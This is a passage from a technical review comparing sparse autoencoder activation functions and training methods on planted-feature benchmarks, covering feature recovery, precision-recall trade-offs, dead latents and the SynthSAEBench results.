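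The faster method made it practical to run the whole grid, so Plascencia trained another 3,300 autoencoders to cover all 165 cells. None of them recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features, which leaves 2,200 informative failures. The best cell matched 4.6% of the features. Every fit used the same planted dictionary, however, so even this many runs give little evidence about how results vary between dictionaries.

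Every setting in the grid has more active features than the single-score limit allows. If all features have equal strength, the limit is 5.8, which is below the eight active features with no nesting but above the 4.1 with full nesting. When strengths vary between 1 and 2, the average squared strength is 7/3, and a threshold must still catch features of strength 1. The limit then falls to 64/(2 × 7/3 × ln 256), or about 2.5. An L1 search with the true dictionary should handle about 17 active features, so the sparse codes are recoverable in principle across the whole grid.

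Shrinkage can't be the direct cause of the failure. Even at λ = 0.01, a feature firing alone at strength 1 would lose only 1% of its strength. The earlier formula for the pull on a decoder column implies that an otherwise correct column would turn by a fraction of a degree, far less than the 18° needed to miss the threshold. Plascencia suggests that shrinkage may explain the decline between λ = 0.003 and 0.01, but notes that the experiment doesn't isolate it. This explanation is possible because a code with 120 active latents has many faint outputs, which lose a larger share of their strength when reduced by 0.01, but in that range the autoencoder has already learned the wrong code.

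The penalties may have been too weak. In the early Conjecture test, λ worked when it was between 1.5% and 15% of the average feature strength, while Plascencia's largest λ is about 0.7%. The two tests differ in dimension and density, so this comparison doesn't show that a larger λ would have worked, and the falling cosine at λ = 0.01 is a reason to doubt it. But no autoencoder in the table had an L0 close to the data's, and earlier experiments showed that the wrong L0 alone can produce wrong directions.

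The grid therefore shows that plain L1 training can fail over a wide range of settings. It doesn't show how steep the transition to recovery is, because no setting came close to recovery.

### The nearest comparison of ReLU and TopK

Choi and colleagues did cross the transition, with both L1-trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders. They increased the number of planted features from 3,072 to 12,288 while keeping 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features. Each autoencoder trained for five passes over a million samples, with three seeds per setting. The TopK autoencoders used k = 60.

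The second column of the table is an estimate of how hard selection would be with perfect encoder rows. It gives the share of the 60 highest scores that would belong to absent features if 60 features were active at equal strength.

| Planted features | Wrong selections with perfect rows | L0 of ReLU | MCC of ReLU | MCC of TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 18% | 67 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 23% | 77 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
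| 9,216 | 26% | 63 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 28% | 87 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

TopK failed before the L1-trained ReLU autoencoder did. At 9,216 features, TopK's MCC was not far above the roughly 0.14 expected from random columns, while ReLU still scored 0.777. Their L0s were almost equal at that size, so sparsity is unlikely to explain the gap. This is the best available evidence on where the transition occurs, and it favours ReLU.

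TopK's transition looks steeper than ReLU's on a linear axis, but the two are almost equally steep on a logarithmic one. TopK's MCC fell by 0.58 between 6,144 and 9,216 features, while ReLU's largest drop was 0.41, between 9,216 and 12,288. Both steps added 3,072 features, but the first multiplied the dictionary size by 1.5 and the second by 1.33. Per unit of ln N, the slopes are 1.44 for TopK and 1.43 for ReLU. Four sizes are too few to locate the steepest part of either curve.

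The selection limit alone explains little of these results. The simple limit falls only from 48 to 41 active features across the four sizes, so 60 exceeds it at every size, yet both activations learned excellent directions at the smallest size. With perfect rows, the share of wrong selections would rise gradually from 18% to 28%. The learned directions collapse far more abruptly, which suggests that the collapse happens during training, as wrong columns and wrong selections reinforce each other.

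A shortage of examples may contribute, because the number of samples stayed fixed as the dictionary grew. The average feature fired about 19,500 times in the smallest test and 4,900 times in the largest. But Choi and colleagues' own algorithm recovered the dictionary almost perfectly from the same data at all four sizes, and it also did so when some features were much rarer than others. The algorithm replaces the encoder with an L1 search for every sample, refits the selected strengths before each decoder update, and penalises very similar columns that are active together. Changing how the code is inferred moved the transition further than switching between ReLU and TopK did.

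The refit inside that algorithm removes shrinkage during training. On the language model Pythia-160M, sparse coding without the refit or the similarity penalty left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, and adding only the refit left none dead. The version without a refit needed twice the λ to reach a similar L0, so the two versions differed in penalty strength as well as shrinkage. This makes it plausible that shrinkage can move the transition when the penalty is large, unlike in Plascencia's grid. Choi and colleagues did not repeat this ablation on planted data.

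Choi and colleagues' smallest test also makes Plascencia's result look less like a general failure of L1 training. Both tests have four features per dimension, and the 0.078 active features per dimension in Choi and colleagues' test is within Plascencia's range of 0.064 to 0.125. For a known dictionary, the L1 limit depends only on these two ratios, and both tests are well inside it. The obvious difference is the sparsity of the trained autoencoders. Choi and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder had an L0 of 67 on data with 60 active features, while the autoencoders in Plascencia's penalty table had L0s of 75 to 122 on data with about six.

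### The comparison that is still missing

No one appears to have published a rerun of Plascencia's grid with gated, TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU encoders, which Plascencia names as a next step. *HiPACE* (2026) maps how trained TopK autoencoders behave on planted hierarchies, but it measures absorption, in which a parent's latent stops firing when the child's latent fires, rather than recovery of the whole dictionary. It is therefore unknown whether another activation would avoid the diffuse phase. TopK with k = 8 could not produce a code with 75 active latents, but it could still learn wrong columns and reconstruct badly.

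A decisive experiment would keep Plascencia's generator without the nested pairs and vary the average number of active features from 1 to about 20, which spans from below the single-score limit to just above the limit for an L1 search. Every encoder would train at the data's L0 and at levels somewhat below and above it, with the same samples, initial columns and treatment of dead latents. The L1 runs would need penalties much larger than 0.01. Repeating the experiment with several planted dictionaries would show whether the result depends on which dictionary is drawn.

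Repeating the test with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features, and again at four times that size, would separate the transition's location from its steepness. For each encoder, the location could be the number of active features at which half of the dictionary passes a cosine threshold, and the width the range over which that share falls from 90% to 10%. Reporting results at thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, along with the plain MCC, would show how much of the steepness comes from the scoring. A second experiment could then bring back nested pairs, keeping each child as common as its parent's other features would be, so that nesting and rarity no longer change together.

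The smallest version would take about 29 hours on one graphics card, plus the time needed to tune the penalties. It would have 180 cells, covering five encoders, 12 densities and three L0 levels. Plascencia's faster method took under ten minutes to train 20 autoencoders in one cell.

Comparing the gated and L1-trained encoders would be most informative, since only the L1-trained encoder trains its decoder on shrunken strengths. If their transitions coincided at matched L0, shrinkage would have little effect on recovery. If TopK or JumpReLU did better than both, the advantage would more likely come from how they control sparsity. An L1 search with a refit, run on the same data, would show how much any one-pass encoder could be improved.

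## What each activation costs in false positives and missed firings

Even when a latent's decoder column matches a planted feature perfectly, the latent can fire when the feature is absent or fail to fire when it is present. MCC doesn't measure either error. How often they occur depends partly on the encoder's cutoff and partly on how rare the feature is, which no activation function can change.

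### One rare feature

Suppose a feature fires on 1% of samples, with an average strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The encoder row of its latent equals the feature's direction, and interference adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.95. These figures roughly match a feature in the SynthSAEBench data described below.

When the feature is absent, the latent's score is pure interference, centred on zero. When the feature is present, the score is centred on 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.07. With a cutoff of 2.25, halfway between the two averages, the latent catches 98% of the feature's firings and fires wrongly on 0.9% of the samples without it. Precision is only 53%, because samples without the feature are 99 times as common as samples with it. Raising the cutoff to 3 removes more than nine tenths of the false positives but misses another 6% of the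 feature's firings. Precision and recall are then both about 92%.

The next table repeats the calculation for a more common feature and a rarer one. Recall stays at 98% and 92% for the two cutoffs because it depends only on the samples that contain the feature.

| Share of samples with the feature | Precision at a cutoff of 2.25 | Precision at a cutoff of 3 | Cutoff with the fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
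| 10% | 92% | 99% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 53% | 92% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 54% | 3.6 |

The cutoff with the fewest errors is the score at which a sample is equally likely to have the feature or not. Rarer features need a higher cutoff, but it rises by only 1 when a feature becomes a hundred times rarer.

These figures are the same for a JumpReLU with a threshold of 3 and a ReLU with a bias of −3. But the ReLU outputs only 1.5 for a typical score of 4.5, and tripling its output to correct this would also triple the spread, from 1.07 to 3.2.

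The ReLU's false positives have small outputs, which makes them easy to remove. With a cutoff of 3, the average false positive has a score of 3.26, so the JumpReLU outputs 3.26 and the ReLU only 0.26. If a ReLU has a bias of −2.25, discarding every output below 0.75 has the same effect as a cutoff of 3 and raises precision from 53% to 92% without retraining. The ReLU therefore doesn't make the trade-off between false positives and missed firings worse for a given set of scores. If L1 training detects features less well in practice, it must produce worse encoder rows or cutoffs.

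### A benchmark with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench allows that comparison on data with several complications missing from simpler planted tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave 16,384 features random directions in 768 dimensions, then adjusted the directions slightly to reduce their overlaps. The absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in the vectors of Gemma-2-2b.

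A few features are very common and most are rare. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below its root and four children per parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, at most one of the four siblings fires at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

The generator also adds random correlations by drawing correlated normal variables, one per feature. Each feature fires when its variable exceeds a threshold. With the default settings, the typical correlation between two of these variables is only about 0.05, so the family trees create much stronger dependencies.

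The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because a real language model probably has more features than an autoencoder trained on it has latents. An average sample has about 34 active features, and about 25 of them are among the 4,096 most common. The other nine mostly have no latent of their own, so they add interference that the autoencoder can't fully reconstruct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design on 200 million samples at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45, with five seeds per level. For L1 and JumpReLU, the controller described earlier keeps L0 on target. To avoid overshooting, it shrinks its corrections a hundredfold whenever L0 is already moving towards the target. In L1 training, the penalty rises gradually during the first third of the run before the controller takes over.

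For each latent, the benchmark finds the feature closest to its decoder column and measures how well the latent's firing predicts when that feature fires. It then averages the scores over latents, so a feature that fires on 0.1% of samples counts as much as one that fires on 10%.

### L1 training does worse at the same L0

The comparison includes two designs that change more than the activation function. A Matryoshka autoencoder uses BatchTopK but reconstructs each sample four times, using its first 128, first 512, first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents. This encourages it to put common, general features in the early latents. A matching pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It picks the decoder column with the highest dot product with the input, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made k selections.

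Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages over the five seeds. The last column, calculated from their count of distinct features, is the number of latents that duplicate another latent's closest feature.

| Design | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 25 | Explained variance at L0 25 | Duplicate latents at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 419 |
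| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 47 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 67 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 5 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 704 |

At an L0 of 25, L1 training scores about 0.18 lower in F1 and 0.15 lower in MCC than JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The standard deviation between seeds is below 0.005 for every score in the table except the number of duplicates, so random variation between training runs can't explain these gaps. The low MCC shows that the L1 autoencoder's columns are worse, so a refit would not raise its scores to match the other two.

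Faint firings may account for some of the difference. An L1 penalty puts little pressure on the encoder to remove them, so faint false positives can use up part of the L0 budget. To keep L0 on target, the controller must then raise λ, which also removes weak genuine firings. Across all designs and L0 levels, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot precision from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, but recall only from about 0.6 to 0.9. The weakest designs therefore seem to lose more to false positives than to missed firings.

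The L1 penalty also does little to prevent duplicates, because it is the same for one latent at strength 4 as for two identical latents at strength 2. A limit on L0 counts the second latent as an extra firing, which pushes training to use that firing for something else. This would help explain why about a tenth of the L1 autoencoder's latents are duplicates.

These results are the strongest evidence from planted dictionaries against L1 training, but they don't isolate the effect of the activation function. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's initial settings and the auxiliary losses to suit their data, while L1 training followed a standard recipe without an auxiliary loss. They also didn't try pruning faint outputs from L1 autoencoders trained with a weaker penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes worked better than a strong penalty on a language model.

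The ranking also reverses the one in Choi and colleagues' test, where L1 training kept better directions than TopK as the dictionary grew. The family trees or the shortage of latents could explain the difference.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well, even though JumpReLU can learn a different threshold for every latent. The worked example suggests that this flexibility matters little here because the best cutoff changes slowly with a feature's frequency, and average strengths in the benchmark vary only between 4 and 5. A BatchTopK latent can also raise its own cutoff through a negative bias, which slightly lowers its output. At high L0, JumpReLU did slightly worse than BatchTopK, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why.

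Switching from BatchTopK to Matryoshka training kept the same activation function but raised F1 by 0.15 at an L0 of 25, almost as much as the gap between L1 and BatchTopK. It also lowered explained variance, so a researcher who ranked these designs by reconstruction would have rejected the one that detected features best.

### How L0 trades one error for the other

Some of the benchmark's trade-off between precision and recall is unavoidable. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active per sample. If each latent tracks one of these features, an autoencoder with an L0 of 45 must make at least 20 false firings per sample, and one with an L0 of 15 must miss at least 10 genuine firings.

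In Chanin's audit, which used one autoencoder of each design at each L0 level, F1 for L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK was highest at an L0 of 15, not the 25 one might expect, and fell steadily as L0 rose. F1 for the Matryoshka autoencoder peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the lower optimum to absorption, in which a child's latent fires in place of its parent's. An autoencoder with absorption needs fewer than 25 active latents per sample, and any extra ones can be false positives. Averaging scores over latents also understates the harm. Parents are more common than their children, so their missed firings can be a large share of all firings but lower the scores of relatively few latents.

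MCC rose slightly or levelled off as L0 increased, because a latent can fire too often and still have an accurate column. For L1 training, increasing L0 from 20 to 25 lowered F1 from 0.578 to 0.556 but raised MCC from 0.583 to 0.604. L0 also affects the comparison between designs. Matryoshka training leads BatchTopK by 0.15 in F1 at an L0 of 25, but by only 0.04 at 20.

### How well a linear score can do

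To find out how much better a linear detector could be, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. They used two million samples labelled with the true firings, and chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 on separate validation data. On test samples, the probes averaged a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974, compared with an F1 of about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

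Like a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a probe selects features by computing one linear score and comparing it with a cutoff. The activation function therefore doesn't prevent an F1 of 0.97 on these data. The autoencoders lack the right encoder rows and cutoffs, which they have to learn from reconstruction without labels.

The probes' rows probably detect features better than the true feature directions do. In the worked example, a row equal to the true direction gives a best F1 of about 0.92 for a feature that fires 1% of the time, and less for rarer features. A probe can improve on this by turning its row away from very common features, which cause a large share of the interference. It can also use the family trees, since strong evidence for a parent makes its child more likely. A one-pass encoder can make both adjustments too.

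Even a perfect encoder would not reach an MCC of 1 in this test. In Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a decoder with 4,096 columns learned from the true activations had an MCC of about 0.87. The shortfall comes from features that have no latent. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children do not, and whenever the parent fires, one of the four fires at the same strength. The best column for the parent then includes a quarter of each child's direction, and its cosine with the parent's direction is 0.89. BatchTopK's MCC of 0.757 is fairly close to what a dictionary of this size allows, while the L1 score of 0.604 is well below it.

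### More passes over each sample

The probes show that one pass is enough for good detection on these data. Matching pursuit, which makes 25 passes when k is 25, had the highest explained variance in the table but the lowest F1, so a more powerful encoder can make detection worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether overlaps between features were responsible by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions decreased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching pursuit's MCC and F1 also fell. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps to reconstruct the data without learning the features.

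A rough calculation supports this. Greedily selecting 25 of 4,096 random columns would explain about 70% of any vector in 256 dimensions, but only about 20% in 1,536. A method that chooses columns this freely can therefore reconstruct low-dimensional data well even if its columns match the true features poorly.

A few rounds of refinement can still help. Chanin later had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, search for improvements to the Matryoshka autoencoder on the same benchmark. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes the resulting design, which raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its changes included starting training with a high k and gradually lowering it, and using an encoder that refines its first outputs by comparing the reconstruction with the input, then selecting latents again. More than three rounds of refinement increased explained variance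 but made the latents track the features less well, as with matching pursuit.

In a comment on that work, another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 with a correction applied only after training. For each active latent, the method subtracts every other latent's contribution from the input and switches the latent off if too little of its direction remains.

In the worked example, if an autoencoder perfectly reconstructed all the other features that have latents, subtracting them would leave interference from only the nine untracked features. The standard deviation of the interference would fall from 0.95 to about 0.49, and a cutoff of 2.25 would then give a precision and recall above 99.9%. In practice, the first set of outputs contains errors, so the subtraction can't be perfect. But because this correction takes place after training, the decoder can't learn to exploit overlaps from it.

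These scores may not apply beyond this benchmark. Chanin suspects that the search fitted its design too closely to one planted dictionary. On language models, the refining encoder seemed to fail with its original step size, and with smaller steps any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise.

### Changing the planted data

In the worked example, interference alone makes detection much worse as the number of dimensions falls. For a feature that fires on 1% of samples, the best possible F1 with the true direction as the encoder row is about 0.99 in 1,536 dimensions, 0.92 in 768 and 0.55 in 256. These limits are the same for a ReLU and a JumpReLU. Going from 768 to 256 dimensions in this example has a larger effect than the choice of activation does in the main comparison.

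Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the random correlations between features, from none to more than twice the default scale. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on MCC. Explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, whose decline seemed to come from dead latents. One would expect better reconstruction and slightly worse detection if columns blend features that fire together, as in the earlier tests with too low an L0. The effect was small, perhaps because the family trees and the overlaps between directions already cause most of the errors.

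Making the firing strengths vary more raised MCC and lowered F1 for all the designs. Strong firings stand out more clearly from interference, which makes a feature's direction easier to learn, but weak firings become harder to detect. If the standard deviation of the strengths in the worked example rises from 0.5 to 2 while the interference stays the same, a latent with a cutoff of 3 detects 75% of firings instead of 92%.

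At the widest spread, L1 training had the best MCC of all the designs, a result Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot explain. L1 training may have improved partly because shrinkage removes a constant amount, so it matters less on the strongest firings, which also influence a column's updates the most. But that doesn't explain why L1 training overtook designs with no shrinkage. The result does show that an L1 penalty doesn't inevitably cause the large MCC deficit seen at the default settings.

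With a deeper hierarchy of two children per parent and six levels below each root, Matryoshka training still detected features best, and matching pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

### Dead latents

A dead latent misses every firing of the feature it should represent. L1 training had no trouble with dead latents as long as the penalty rose gradually at the start. Matching pursuit had none in any setting. BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders had some at an L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss intended to revive them. Those latents still fired occasionally, which suggests training had reached a poor solution in which they were almost useless.

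JumpReLU was the most sensitive to its initial settings. With Anthropic's recommended defaults (a threshold of 0.1 and decoder columns of length 0.1), about 200 of the 4,096 latents were dead, which could lower average recall by as much as five percentage points. Raising both values to 0.5 removed most of the dead latents, and replacing JumpReLU's usual auxiliary loss with TopK's removed more. The TopK loss also gave slightly better autoencoders at every L0.

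Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar number of dead latents when they trained a JumpReLU autoencoder of the same size on GPT-2 small with the default settings. This part of the planted result seems to carry over, though they don't know what causes the sensitivity. A comparison that used the defaults for every activation would have made JumpReLU look worse for reasons unrelated to its threshold.

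### Gated and plain TopK encoders

SynthSAEBench does not include gated or plain TopK encoders, so its results don't show how those two compare with the others. For TopK, the earlier estimate of the errors caused by a fixed k gives a rough idea. If about 25 tracked features are active on average and fire independently, a TopK encoder with k = 25 that ranked features perfectly would miss about 8% of firings and make as many false ones, so its precision and recall would both be about 92%. Family trees could make the number of active features vary more, which would increase these errors. But BatchTopK doesn't fix the number of active latents per sample and still reached an F1 of only 0.73 at that L0, so errors in ranking features are probably the larger problem for both.

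The gated encoder is harder to predict because it uses an L1 penalty to learn which latents to select but trains its decoder on unshrunk strengths. It might have decoder columns as accurate as JumpReLU's and still produce the false positives seen with L1 training.

Wieciech and colleagues tested gated encoders on planted data and found that a gated encoder with signed outputs matched an ordinary one with twice as many latents. If a fraction p of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed encoder needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents, or 9,000 instead of 10,000 when a fifth of the features are paired. This result concerns the number of latents a dictionary needs and doesn't show whether gating produces fewer false positives than an L1 penalty or a JumpReLU.

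Signed features also make firings harder to score. If a feature is positive on half of its firings and negative on the rest, an ordinary gated encoder needs two latents for it, and each has a recall of at most 50% and an F1 of at most 0.67. A fair test would combine the two latents before measuring recall.

Wieciech and colleagues also found many dead latents in ordinary gated autoencoders trained on language models. On the output of one layer of Pythia-1B, 73% of the 32,768 latents were dead at an L0 of about 59. On a layer of SmolLM3-3B, 83% were dead at an L0 of about 77. These autoencoders may have had more latents than they needed, so the figures don't show how many features they missed. But they suggest that a planted test of gated encoders should count dead latents separately from other missed firings.

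More results for gated and TopK encoders come from real language models, but they reveal little about false positives. *SAEBench*, Neuronpedia's suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs and often found them difficult to tell apart.

One of the suite's main tests, sparse probing, trains a classifier on a few latents to predict a property of the input. The classifier can learn its own threshold for each latent's output, so it can ignore faint false positives. Chanin applied a version of this test to the planted data, using a classifier with 16 latents to detect a single feature on a balanced set of samples. Its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, including those with poor F1 scores. Across the autoencoders, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.49 with MCC but −0.22 with F1. Two activations can therefore look equally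 good on this test even if one fires wrongly far more often.
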